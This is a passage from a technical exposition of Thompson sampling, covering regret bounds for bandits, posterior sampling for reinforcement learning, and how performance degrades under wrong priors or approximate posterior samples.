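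The learner must also compare all the actions under the same sampled hypothesis. This makes no difference when the arms are independent, but it does when they share an unknown. Suppose that a new drug comes as a pill or an injection. If the drug is strong, the pill cures 80% of patients and the injection 85%. If it is weak, the figures are 20% and 25%. The old drug cures 50%, and the new drug is equally likely to be strong or weak. The pill can't be the best choice, since the injection beats it either way. A learner that draws one hypothesis for all the treatments will pick the injection half the time and the old drug half the time. A learner that drew separately for each treatment would, a quarter of the time, draw "strong" for the pill and "weak" for the injection. It would then choose the pill, which it could have ruled out from the start.

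Once the learner has sampled a complete hypothesis, it can choose an action as if that hypothesis were true. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with a commuter who doesn't know the average travel times on a road network with 184,756 possible routes. Each morning she draws a travel time for every stretch of road from her posterior, then uses a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the quickest route under those times. In their simulations, her performance quickly approached that of someone who knew the true times. A greedy commuter and one who sometimes took a random route both did much worse. In another simulation, where traffic conditions slowed many roads at once, a commuter whose posterior accounted for these shared delays did substantially better than one who treated each road's delay as independent.

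The maximization can also be easier than in UCB algorithms. Russo and Van Roy give the example of choosing an action from a region bounded by linear constraints when the reward is a linear function of the action's features. Finding the best action under one sampled hypothesis is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Maximizing the upper confidence bound over the same region is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Thompson sampling also works without a formula for the posterior if the learner can draw samples from it.

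The learner has to draw a new sample in every round. If it kept its first sample in the two-arm example, it would pull arm 2 forever with probability 27.5% and arm 1 forever otherwise, and no later evidence could correct the choice. When it redraws each round, an unlucky sample determines only one pull.

Redrawing also lets the learner return to a good arm after a bad start. Suppose the best arm fails on its first few pulls and the learner then goes a long time without pulling it. As the other arms collect many pulls, their posteriors narrow around their true rates, which are lower than the best arm's. The best arm's posterior stays wide, and because it gets a new draw each round, one of its draws eventually exceeds those of the other arms. Kaufmann and colleagues used this idea to prove that the best arm is very unlikely to go without pulls for long. They describe controlling the number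 of pulls of the best arm as the main difficulty in analysing the algorithm.

### What does the rule as a whole optimize?

Step 2 maximizes reward under one sampled hypothesis for one round. It doesn't account for what the learner might find out from the pull or plan for later rounds, yet the rule still explores. In *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) try to explain this by recasting the two-armed version of the rule as solving an optimization problem afresh in each round.

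Let M be the reward that someone who knew which arm was better could expect in the next round, averaged over the posterior. Let x be the learner's own expected reward in that round. With two arms, choosing how often to pull each one amounts to choosing x somewhere between the two posterior means. A greedy learner sets x to the higher mean, and exploring more brings x down. The theorem states that Thompson sampling's expected reward is

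$$x^{\text{TS}}=\arg\min_x\left[(M-x)^2+\nu x\right],\qquad \nu=\operatorname{Cov}\big(\theta_1-\theta_2,\ \operatorname{sign}(\theta_1-\theta_2)\big),$$

where the covariance is taken over the posterior. The first term penalizes lost reward and pushes the learner towards the better-looking arm. The second term penalizes greed, with a strength of ν. The covariance is large when the learner is unsure which arm is better and the difference between them could be big. In the example with 12 pulls, M is 0.709, x is 0.621 and ν is 0.176. With ten times the data, ν falls to about 0.02.

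The theorem is correct, but it proves less than the phrase "online optimization" may suggest. Setting the derivative to zero puts the minimum at x = M − ν/2. The proof then shows that ν is twice M − x<sup>TS</sup>, which is Thompson sampling's expected regret in the next round. But any rule for two arms, even tossing a coin, solves a problem of the same form if ν is set to twice that rule's own expected regret, so the form of the equation is no evidence that a rule is good. The theorem is informative because, for Thompson sampling, ν is a recognizable measure of uncertainty about which arm is better. The algorithm itself draws a hypothesis and picks the arm with the highest expected reward under it, without ever calculating ν or solving this problem.

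The formula shows that exploration is sensitive to ν. Halving ν in the 12-pull example would reduce arm 2's share from 27.5% to about 1%. Qu and colleagues prove that for any constant other than one, there is a prior under which multiplying ν by that constant makes the learner commit entirely to one arm even though the other may be better.

They also compare Thompson sampling with a policy that does plan ahead. It minimizes the sum, over all future rounds, of the squared expected regret in each round. They chose this objective because a small total guarantees a low bound on ordinary regret over any number of rounds. The optimal policy solves a problem of the same form as the one above, but with a different ν. This ν measures the conflict between immediate reward and reducing later regret, so it is high when one arm promises more reward now and the other would do more to reduce later regret.

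Thompson sampling responds to uncertainty even when the arm with the higher expected reward is also the more informative one. In one example, the posterior for arm 1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, while the posterior for arm 2 has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Arm 1 has the higher expected reward, and pulling it would also give the learner far more information. Thompson sampling still pulls arm 2 about 42% of the time, because that is the probability that arm 2 is better.

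In simulations with flat priors and two arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1, an approximation of the optimal policy had 30% less regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. One step of a standard method for improving policies removed about 90% of this difference. These are short runs on a very small problem, and the benchmark minimizes a bound on regret rather than regret itself. Still, the results show that Thompson sampling is not the optimal solution to the problem that Qu and colleagues use to explain it, and that looking ahead can help.

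The formula for two arms does not extend directly to larger problems. Thompson sampling can still compare each arm with the best of the others, but this requires a separate comparison for every arm. The policy that minimizes squared regret splits its pulls in any round between at most two arms, however many there are. Thompson sampling gives some chance to every arm that might be the best, so with a hundred untried arms and identical priors, it starts by giving each a 1% chance.

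## How close to optimal is Thompson sampling?

Researchers who call Thompson sampling near-optimal mean that its regret grows about as slowly as any algorithm's could. They take the reward as given, so their proofs hold no matter which outcomes someone has chosen to count as successes.

Showing that an algorithm is close to optimal requires an upper bound on its regret and a lower bound showing that no algorithm could do much better. Below, K is the number of arms and T is the number of rounds. Arm i has a true average reward of μ<sub>i</sub>, the best arm has μ\*, and the gap between them is Δ<sub>i</sub> = μ\* − μ<sub>i</sub>. All logarithms are natural.

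### Regret on a fixed set of arms

A learner has to pull an arm to rule it out. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins, who had revived the bandit problem three decades earlier, worked out how many pulls this takes. For arms that pay 0 or 1, a learner must in the long run pull each worse arm at least about ln T / kl(μ<sub>i</sub>, μ\*) times, where

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

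This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one pull of arm i provides against the hypothesis that the arm is as good as the best one. A learner that wrongly dismisses an arm may lose reward in every remaining round, so it has to reduce the chance of that mistake to about one in T, which takes about ln T units of evidence.

The lower bound covers only learners whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the arms' success rates. Without this condition the bound would be false, because a learner that always pulls arm 1 has no regret when arm 1 is best, though it does badly when another arm is best.

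The regret is the number of pulls times the gap. Suppose two arms have success rates of 0.7 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.087, so over 10,000 rounds a good learner pulls the worse arm about 106 times and loses about 21 successes. Over the next 90,000 rounds, it would lose only five more. Sampling actions in proportion to their rewards, as in the earlier comparison, would lose about 830 successes in the first 10,000 rounds.

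Kaufmann and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling matches this lower bound. For every ε > 0,

$$\text{Regret}(T)\le(1+\varepsilon)\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*}\frac{\Delta_i(\ln T+\ln\ln T)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}+C,$$

where C depends on ε and the arms but not on T. As T grows, C and ln ln T become negligible next to ln T. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound approaches one.

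The theorem assumes that rewards are 0 or 1 and that the learner starts with a flat prior on each arm. It holds for every fixed set of success rates, so the rates need not have been drawn from the learner's prior. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, Thompson sampling also had lower regret than the best rival algorithms known to be asymptotically optimal.

The theorem describes long-run behavior, which can take many rounds to appear if two arms are nearly equal. With success rates of 0.70 and 0.69, the Lai–Robbins formula gives a regret of about 390 after 10,000 rounds, but pulling the worse arm every time would lose only 100 successes on average. The formula applies only in the limit, so it gives no useful information about those 10,000 rounds.

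### The hardest arms for a given number of rounds

Another way to measure performance is to fix the number of rounds and find the arms that cause the most regret. Regret is highest when the gap in mean reward between the best arm and the others is moderate. A learner notices a large gap quickly, and a tiny one adds little regret even if the learner never notices it.

A learner needs roughly 1/Δ² pulls of each arm to detect a gap of Δ between their mean rewards. If it spreads T rounds evenly over K arms, each arm gets T/K pulls, so the learner will probably miss gaps smaller than about √(K/T). If it pulls an arm that is worse by this much in every round, its regret is T × √(K/T), or √(KT). With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, this gap is about 0.03 and the regret is about 316. A formal version of this argument shows that for every algorithm, there are arms on which its regret is at least a constant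 multiple of √(KT).

Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that Thompson sampling with flat priors has regret of at most a fixed constant times √(KT ln T) on every set of arms. Ignoring constants, this upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of √(ln T), which is about 3 for 10,000 rounds. The result solved a problem that other researchers had posed at a conference the same year. The proof is for rewards of 0 or 1, but it extends to rewards in between if the learner converts each one to 0 or 1 at random. After a reward of 0.3, for example, the learner tosses a coin that lands heads 30% of the time and records heads as a success.

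Agrawal and Goyal's proof shows why the learner can't keep pulling a bad arm for long. They pick a threshold y between the bad arm's true success rate and the best arm's, and call p the probability that the best arm's draw exceeds y. When the bad arm's draw is below y, it can win only if the best arm's draw is also below y, which has probability 1 − p. From this, they show that in rounds where the bad arm's draw is below y, the learner pulls the bad arm at most (1 − p)/p times as often as the best arm. If p is 0.9, the bound is one ninth.

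As the best arm is pulled more, its posterior concentrates around a rate above y, so p approaches one and the ratio falls exponentially. The bad arm's own draw can still exceed y, but this becomes unlikely after a number of pulls proportional to ln T.

Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, removed the logarithm for Bayesian regret. They proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling has

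$$\text{Bayesian regret}\le 14\sqrt{KT}$$

under any prior, including one that makes the arms depend on each other. They also point out that under some priors, every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20. The two bounds differ by a factor of 280, but they grow at the same rate. No algorithm can therefore guarantee slower growth across all priors, however cleverly it plans ahead.

These Bayesian bounds assume that the learner's prior is right. Regret could also be high in rare cases even when its average over the prior is low. By Markov's inequality, though, the prior probability that the regret exceeds ten times its average is at most 10%.

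A more informative prior can stop regret from growing. Suppose doctors know that one of two drugs cures 80% of patients and the other 60%, but not which is which. Every patient then provides evidence about both drugs. If the drug the doctors are using cures about 80% of patients, they can become increasingly sure that the other one is worse without trying it again. For two-armed problems like this one, Bubeck and Liu prove that a version of Thompson sampling has regret of at most Δ + 578/Δ, no matter how many rounds there are. The bound is very loose (it allows 2,890 lost recoveries in this example), and they did not try to tighten the constant.

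### Why a posterior draw keeps regret low

The proof of the 14√(KT) bound starts from an argument by Russo and Van Roy. It uses the matching property from the previous section: given the history, the learner's action has the same distribution as the optimal action.

Let U<sub>t</sub> be any function that assigns a number to each action and depends only on the history before round t. Write A<sub>t</sub> for the action taken and A\* for the best action. Since the two have the same distribution given the history, the average of U<sub>t</sub>(A<sub>t</sub>) equals the average of U<sub>t</sub>(A\*). Adding one and subtracting the other therefore leaves the expected regret in round t unchanged:

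$$\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(A^*)-f_\theta(A_t)]=\mathbb{E}[U_t(A_t)-f_\theta(A_t)]+\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(A^*)-U_t(A^*)].$$

If U<sub>t</sub> is an upper confidence bound, a value that the true average reward of each action is very unlikely to exceed, then the last term is zero or negative except in the rare cases where the bound fails. The other term is how much the bound overestimates the average reward of the action the learner took. Regret is therefore small once the learner has accurate estimates for the actions it keeps taking.

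The new drug from the first section can serve as a check. After one failure, the probability that it is strong is 20%. The learner gives it to the next patient with probability 0.2 and otherwise uses the old drug, which cures half of all patients. It makes a mistake if the drug is strong and it chooses the old one, or if the drug is weak and it chooses the new one. Either mistake lowers the patient's chance of recovery by 0.3, so the expected regret is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.096 recoveries.

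For the other side of the equation, set U to 0.8 for the new drug and 0.5 for the old one, the highest cure rate each could have. The best drug's cure rate always equals its U value, so the last term is zero. The old drug contributes nothing to the other term because its cure rate is known. The new drug has an expected cure rate of 0.32, so U exceeds it by 0.48, and the learner chooses it with probability 0.2. The product is again 0.096.

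To get a bound for K arms, Russo and Van Roy use confidence intervals that shrink in proportion to 1/√n after n pulls of an arm. Summed over n pulls, these widths add up to about 2√n. With T pulls to divide among the arms, the total is greatest if every arm gets an equal share, and it is then 2√(KT). Each width also carries a factor of 2√(2 + 6 ln T), which makes it unlikely that any interval fails. The result is

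$$\text{Bayesian regret}\le 2K+4\sqrt{KT(2+6\ln T)}.$$

The learner never calculates U<sub>t</sub>, which is used only in the proof, so the guarantee holds for every possible choice of confidence bounds, including the tightest. The designers of a UCB algorithm have to choose its bounds in advance, and its regret depends on how well they choose. Russo and Van Roy suggest that this is why Thompson sampling did much better than several UCB algorithms in their simulations.

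The argument also works when there are too many actions to try them all. If each action has d known features and its average reward is a linear function of them, every pull helps the learner estimate the same d unknown coefficients. The regret is then of order d√T ln T, even if there are infinitely many actions.

### Regret and information

The bounds so far ignore what the learner knows at the start. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) derives a bound that accounts for this knowledge by comparing the reward the learner gives up with how much it learns.

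They measure initial uncertainty by the entropy of the best action,

$$H=-\sum_a P(A^*=a)\ln P(A^*=a).$$

The entropy H is zero if one action is certain to be the best, and reaches its maximum, ln K, if all K actions are equally likely to be. The information gained in a round is the expected fall in H. The information ratio Γ<sub>t</sub> is the square of the expected regret in round t divided by the information gained in that round.

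In the drug example, the expected regret was 0.096. Treating a patient with the new drug would give about 0.126 units of information about which drug is better, and the learner does this with probability 0.2, so it expects to gain about 0.025 units. The information ratio is 0.096²/0.025, or about 0.36. Doctors who always use the old drug expect to lose only 0.06 recoveries every round, but they gain no information, so their ratio is infinite.

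Suppose that the information ratio never exceeds some number Γ. Let r<sub>t</sub> be the expected regret in round t and g<sub>t</sub> the expected information gain. Then r<sub>t</sub> is at most √(Γg<sub>t</sub>), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\Gamma g_t}\le\sqrt{\Gamma T\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t}\le\sqrt{\Gamma HT}.$$

The last step holds because the learner can't gain more information about the best action than it lacked at the start.

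This part of the proof would work for any algorithm with a bounded information ratio. For Thompson sampling, Russo and Van Roy show that the ratio is at most K/2, provided that there are finitely many actions and that rewards lie within a range of 1. They start by asking how much the learner's estimate of an action's reward would rise if it found out that this action was the best. The new drug's estimated cure rate would rise from 0.32 to 0.8. If the rise is x and the action is the best with probability q, a standard inequality due to Pinsker implies that trying the action yields, on average, at least 2qx² units of information about which action is the best. For the new drug, this minimum is 0.092, and the actual figure is 0.126. Because of matching, the learner tries the action with probability q. The action therefore adds qx to the expected regret and at least 2q²x² to the expected information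 gain. Summed over all K actions, the square of the expected regret comes to at most K/2 times the information gain. The resulting bound is

$$\text{Bayesian regret}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 KHT}.$$

For 10,000 rounds and 10 arms that are equally likely to be the best, H is ln 10, or about 2.30, and the bound is about 339, or 0.034 per round. If one arm is the best with probability 91% and each of the others with probability 1%, H falls to 0.50 and the bound to 158.

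The doctors can also calculate the bound before they treat anyone. With two drugs and even odds on which is better, their regret over a hundred patients is at most 8.3 recoveries, compared with 15 if they always used the old drug.

| Result | Assumptions | Bound on regret | 10 arms, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Fixed arms paying 0 or 1, flat priors | About ln T × Σ Δ<sub>i</sub>/kl(μ<sub>i</sub>, μ\*) in the long run | Depends on the gaps |
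| Agrawal and Goyal | Any fixed arms paying 0 or 1, flat priors | Order √(KT ln T) | Constant not specified |
| Russo and Van Roy, from confidence bounds | Average over any prior, rewards from 0 to 1 | 2K + 4√(KT(2 + 6 ln T)) | 9,592 |
| Bubeck and Liu | Average over any prior, rewards from 0 to 1 | 14√(KT) | 4,427 |
| Russo and Van Roy, from information | Average over any prior, rewards within a range of 1 | √(½KHT) | 339 or less |
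| Lower bound for every algorithm | Average over the hardest prior | √(KT)/20 | 16 |

No learner's regret could exceed 10,000 here, so the bound from confidence intervals is almost uninformative. The 14√(KT) bound grows most slowly as the number of arms increases, but its constant is so large that the information bound is lower for any number of arms up to about 10<sup>170</sup>. Under the hardest prior for 10 arms, Thompson sampling's regret is at most about 21 times the lowest any algorithm could achieve.

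For easier priors, the theorems leave more room for improvement. Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound that depends on the prior, so a learner with a helpful prior can't tell from these results how far Thompson sampling is from the best possible algorithm. Better algorithms exist in some cases. If the arms are independent and later rewards are discounted at a constant rate, John Gittins's 1979 method is exactly optimal. Russo and Van Roy also used their analysis to design an algorithm that outperforms Thompson sampling. These algorithms lower the regret on particular problems but can't improve on the √(KT) rate for the hardest ones.

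The factor of K is unavoidable if pulling one arm gives no information about the others. With 184,756 arms, the number of routes the commuter had, this factor makes the bound useless for 10,000 rounds. Entropy contributes much less, since it is at most ln 184,756, or about 12. If rewards depend linearly on d features of each action, the factor K/2 becomes d/2. With 20 features, the bound for the same number of actions and rounds would be about 1,100.

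The entropy of the best action can be infinite if there are infinitely many actions. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) derives a near-optimal bound for linear rewards that does not depend on this entropy. A learner doesn't need to know which of a million nearly identical actions is best, because they all give almost the same reward.

### Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning

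In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, actions also change the learner's situation, which can affect the choices available later. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of each reward and each next state. The learner doesn't know these probabilities, and it may have to accept low rewards for several steps to reach a state with a high one.

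PSRL, short for posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, applies Thompson's rule to such problems. Malcolm Strens proposed it in 2000 as a heuristic. It divides time into episodes of fixed length, each of which begins with a reset to a starting state, and repeats four steps:

1. Sample: draw one complete environment from the posterior, with reward and transition probabilities for every state and action.
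2. Plan: compute the policy that would earn the most reward in the sampled environment. A policy specifies which action to take in each state at each step of the episode.
3. Act: follow this policy for the whole episode.
4. Update: use all the observed rewards and transitions to update the posterior.

The plan covers a whole episode and is optimal for the sampled environment. Computing it is a standard problem that can be solved by working backwards from the last step.

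Keeping the same sample for an entire episode is important for exploration. Suppose a corridor takes ten steps to walk and each episode lasts exactly ten steps. The learner thinks there is a 50% chance of a large prize at the far end, and it can collect a small reward by staying where it is. If it draws one environment per episode, it has a 50% chance of walking the whole corridor in its first episode and finding out whether the prize exists. If it drew a new environment at every step, it would have to draw "prize" ten times in a row to reach the end, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

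The first regret bound for PSRL came from Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. Let S be the number of states, K the number of actions, τ the length of an episode and T the total number of steps. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any prior over environments, they proved that Bayesian regret is of order

$$\tau S\sqrt{KT\ln(SKT)}.$$

Their proof extends the matching argument from actions to environments. Let V(M, π) be the expected reward from following policy π in environment M for one episode. Write M\* for the true environment and π\* for its best policy, and M̂ and π̂ for the sampled environment and the policy that is best in it. Given the history, M\* and M̂ have the same distribution, so V(M\*, π\*) and V(M̂, π̂) have the same average. The expected regret in an episode is therefore

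$$\mathbb{E}[V(M^*,\pi^*)-V(M^*,\hat\pi)]=\mathbb{E}[V(\hat M,\hat\pi)-V(M^*,\hat\pi)].$$

The left side involves the best policy, which the learner doesn't know. The right side is the difference between what the learner's plan would earn in the sampled environment and what it earns in the real one. If the plan earns much less than predicted, the sample must have been wrong about some of the states the learner visited, and the learner now has data about those states. As it collects more data, the samples become more accurate in the parts of the environment that its plans use, and the difference shrinks.

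Osband and colleagues also compared PSRL with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that plans for the most favourable environment consistent with the data. The two had similar theoretical guarantees, but PSRL performed significantly better in simulations on several example problems. The researchers suggest that UCRL2 is too optimistic because it lets its estimates be wrong in the most favourable direction for every state and action at once. A posterior sample is unlikely to contain so many favourable errors. PSRL is also simpler to run because it plans for a single environment, while many optimistic methods must search over a family of them.

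Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, later proved a bound of order τ√(SKT), ignoring logarithms. This is lower than the earlier bound by a factor of √S, but the proof requires a prior under which the transitions from each state and action are independent of all the others. Such a prior can't include knowledge about how the parts of an environment are related, and the ability to use that knowledge is much of the appeal of a Bayesian method.

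In September 2026, Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, announced a proof for arbitrary priors. They show that PSRL, without any modification, has Bayesian regret of order

$$\tau\sqrt{SKT}+S^2K\tau^2,$$

again ignoring logarithms. The leading term matches the lower bound for environments whose rules can vary from one step of an episode to the next. If the rules stay the same throughout, the known lower bound is smaller by a factor of √τ, so the question is still open for that case.

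This was difficult because a sampled environment's errors are connected with the plan made for it. If a sample exaggerates the chance of reaching a certain state, the learner may also overestimate that state's value. Goo and Hong separate these effects by comparing both the sampled and the true environment with the transition frequencies the learner has observed. This leaves the difference between the two environments' estimates of future reward, and they show that its contribution to the leading term is small enough.

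If the proof is correct, it settles a conjecture that had been open for about a decade. But the result is very new, and researchers have found errors in this literature before. For example, Goo and Hong leave one earlier bound out of their comparison because later authors found a mistake in its proof.

The second term in their bound also matters in practice. In an environment with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 20 steps, the bound would exceed the largest possible regret for the first 274,000 steps, or about 13,700 episodes, even if every constant and logarithm were one. PSRL may learn such a small environment far sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Like the earlier results, the theorem assumes that the learner can draw exactly from the posterior and plan perfectly for the environment it draws.

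### Learning without resets

Episodes are a convenient assumption because a mistake can affect only the rest of the current episode. In *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, Agrawal and Jia (2017) studied a learner that is never reset to a starting state. They assume it can get from any state to any other, and define the diameter D as the average number of steps the fastest policy takes between the most distant pair of states. Their guarantee is for worst-case regret, so it holds with high probability in every such environment rather than on average over a prior.

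They originally announced a bound of order D√(SKT), ignoring logarithms, which would have improved on UCRL2. In the latest version, from March 2020, the corrected bound is of order

$$DS\sqrt{KT},$$

compared with a lower bound of order √(DSKT). The two differ by a factor of √(DS), which is about 14 for an environment with 10 states and a diameter of 20. The corrected bound is of the same order as the one already known for UCRL2, so it shows that an algorithm based on posterior sampling can match the guarantee for optimism but not that it can beat it.

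Agrawal and Jia's algorithm also differs from plain PSRL. For each state-action pair that the learner has tried often enough, it draws many sets of transition probabilities from a widened posterior, then plans as if it could choose the most favourable set each time. For the other pairs, it uses a simpler optimistic rule. Agrawal and Jia need this optimism because a worst-case proof can't use the matching argument, which assumes the true environment was drawn from the learner's prior.

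All of these environments have a limited number of states, which the learner can revisit. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption. There, the next observation and reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the learner may never be in the same situation twice. The learner starts with a countable list of possible environments that includes the true one, and gives each a positive prior probability. The possible theories in Scientist AI's world model also form a countable list, since each is a finite set of statements.

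Leike and colleagues' version of Thompson sampling draws an environment from the posterior and follows its optimal policy for a while before drawing again. Rewards are discounted, so they count for less the further away they are, and the length of this period depends on how far ahead the learner has to look before later rewards become negligible. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between the learner's policy and the best policy from the same point onwards shrinks to zero over time.

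A Bayes-optimal agent, which plans ahead to maximize expected discounted reward under its prior, generally has no such guarantee. It may calculate that an experiment isn't worth the lost reward, and then never find out that it was wrong. Thompson sampling keeps trying any environment that still has a reasonable posterior probability, even when a Bayes-optimal agent would calculate that doing so isn't worthwhile.

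A learner can achieve the best possible value from its current position onwards and still have high regret. A learner trapped in a pit acts optimally from then on, because nothing it does makes any difference, but it keeps losing reward compared with a learner that walked around the pit. To bound regret, Leike and colleagues add a recoverability condition. Suppose one learner acts badly and then switches to the optimal policy, while another follows the optimal policy from the beginning. The environment is recoverable if the difference in the value they can expect after the switch shrinks to zero as the switch happens later. In every recoverable environment on the list, Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, given some minor assumptions about discounting. The theorem gives no rate, so the average regret per step could take an extremely long time to become small.

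Without recoverability, even a learner that knows the true environment may have regret that grows in proportion to time. Leike explains why in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The optimal policy for discounted rewards can be short-sighted and take a large reward now even if that means lower rewards forever after, whereas regret counts every step equally.

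## When does Thompson sampling fail to optimize?

The guarantees in the previous section depend on several conditions. The learner's prior must give some probability to the truth, and for the Bayesian bounds it must be exactly right. The learner must draw from the exact posterior and find the best action under each hypothesis it draws. It must also see the results of many decisions, in a world whose rules stay the same while it learns. An AI that reasons about the whole world would break several of these conditions, so it matters how much worse Thompson sampling performs when each one fails.

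### A wrong prior

The bound from Bubeck and Liu covers every prior, but only if the learner's problem really is a random draw from that prior. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, worked out the cost of using the wrong one. Let ε be the total variation distance between the true prior and the learner's, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let B be the largest possible difference in average reward between two arms. Over T rounds, a Thompson sampler with the wrong prior earns at most

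$$2\varepsilon B T^2$$

less, on average, than one with the right prior.

The proof uses the fact that Thompson sampling acts on a single posterior sample, so a small change in the posterior changes the probability of each action by no more than the same amount. Averaged over the histories the learner might have seen, the wrong prior changes the action in any given round with probability at most 2ε. The chance that it changes at least one action in T rounds is then at most 2εT, and the learner can lose at most BT if that happens.

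Suppose the doctors with the two drugs start with odds of 51 to 49 when the true odds are even. Then ε is 0.01 and B is 0.3, so over ten patients they lose at most 0.6 recoveries because of the mistake. Over a hundred patients the bound is 60 recoveries, which is useless because the doctors can't lose more than 30. They would actually lose very little, since a hundred patients are plenty to correct such a small error.

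However, the loss can grow with the square of T if there are far more arms than rounds. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which it is about εT²/2. With a hundred rounds, thousands of arms and an ε of 0.001, the loss is about 5 out of a possible 100. A learner in this position can't try every arm and has to rely on its prior. Their example is a news website that has only a few chances to recommend an article before a new reader leaves.

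With enough time, the prior usually needs only a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability, however small, on the true environment. A learner whose hypotheses leave out the truth may never correct its mistakes. Suppose the old drug cures 40% of patients and the new drug cures 45%, but the doctors still believe that the new drug's rate must be either 80% (strong) or 20% (weak). Each recovery multiplies the odds of strong to weak by four, and each failure divides them by four. Failures are more common, so the doctors become ever more certain that the new drug is weak and go back to the old one. They then lose five recoveries per hundred patients for as long as they keep using it.

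Even a prior that includes the truth can lead to high regret. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, studied arms whose rewards are normally distributed with unknown mean and variance. With a uniform prior on the variance, Thompson sampling achieves the lowest possible regret in the long run, which grows like ln T. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for assuming as little as possible, its expected regret grows at least as fast as some positive power of T.

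Thompson sampling can fail when the better arm's first payouts happen to be low and nearly equal. Suppose that arm 1 pays 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and that the learner knows arm 2 pays 0 on average. The first two pulls of arm 1 pay −0.50 and −0.51. Because these payouts are so close, a learner with the Jeffreys prior concludes that arm 1's payouts hardly vary and that their mean is close to −0.5. The posterior probability that the mean is above zero is about 1 in 41,000, so the learner takes about 41,000 rounds on average to try arm 1 again.

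Two pulls within 0.01 of each other that average less than zero occur about once in 2,250 runs. Halving this distance halves the probability but quadruples the wait, so the rarer coincidences contribute more to the expected regret. The uniform prior prevents this by giving more weight to large variances, so the posterior narrows more slowly after a few similar results. Honda and Takemura note that the Jeffreys prior does well in most runs and call it risky rather than bad.

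### Approximate samples

The matching argument behind the Bayesian bounds requires an exact draw from the posterior, which nobody can make for complicated models. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (October 2026) still relies on an exact draw.

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that even a small error in the sampling distribution can make regret grow linearly if the error never shrinks. They measure the error between the posterior Π and the distribution Q that the learner actually samples from, using a family of divergences that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. KL(Π, Q) is large if Q gives almost no probability to hypotheses that are plausible under Π, and KL(Q, Π) is large if Q favours hypotheses that are implausible under Π.

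Phan and colleagues show that a small KL(Π, Q) isn't enough, using an example with two arms, of which arm 1 is better. In every round, Q divides the probability of each hypothesis that favours arm 1 by a number r slightly above one, and scales up the probabilities of the other hypotheses. KL(Π, Q) is then at most ln r, but the learner pulls the worse arm with probability at least 1 − 1/r no matter how much data it has. If KL(Π, Q) can be as large as 0.01, the learner can keep pulling the worse arm in about 1% of rounds forever. With success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, it then loses about 20 successes in 10,000 rounds, roughly as many as exact Thompson sampling. In a million rounds it loses about 1,990, while exact Thompson sampling loses about 32.

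This learner's regret is linear, so it doesn't optimize in the sense defined at the start, but it can still choose the best arm 99% of the time. A learner that always picks the worst arm also has linear regret, so linear regret is a poor measure of how effective a system is in practice.

An equally small error in the other direction can be much worse. Suppose the posterior probability that arm 2 is better is 99%, and Q discards every hypothesis that favours arm 1. KL(Q, Π) is then ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, and the learner always pulls arm 2. If pulling arm 2 reveals nothing about the difference between the arms, the posterior probability stays at 99% and the error stays the same size. If arm 1 is actually better, the learner makes the wrong choice in every round. This is a practical concern because variational inference, a common way of approximating posteriors, is designed to minimize KL(Q,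 Π).

Phan and colleagues' remedy is to pull a random arm occasionally. The probability of a random pull in round t must shrink to zero as t grows, so that random pulls take up a vanishing share of the rounds. The probabilities must also add up to infinity, so that the learner never stops trying any arm. A probability of 1/t meets both conditions and produces about ten random pulls in the first 10,000 rounds.

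These pulls eventually concentrate the posterior on the best arm. Once the posterior probability that arm 2 is better has fallen to 0.1%, ignoring arm 1 would make KL(Q, Π) about 6.9. As the probability falls further, any fixed limit on the error, even a very large one, will eventually force Q to favour arm 1. Regret then grows more slowly than the number of rounds. However, the theorem gives no rate, and with ten random pulls in 10,000 rounds this could take a long time.

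Random pulls don't help with the 1% mistakes in the earlier construction, because the posterior there already favours the right arm and the mistakes come from the sampler. In the simulations with 50 arms, random pulls also did not help a sampler whose draws were too spread out, but they lowered the regret of variational inference and of ensemble sampling, which uses a handful of models in place of the posterior.

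### Deliberately wider posteriors

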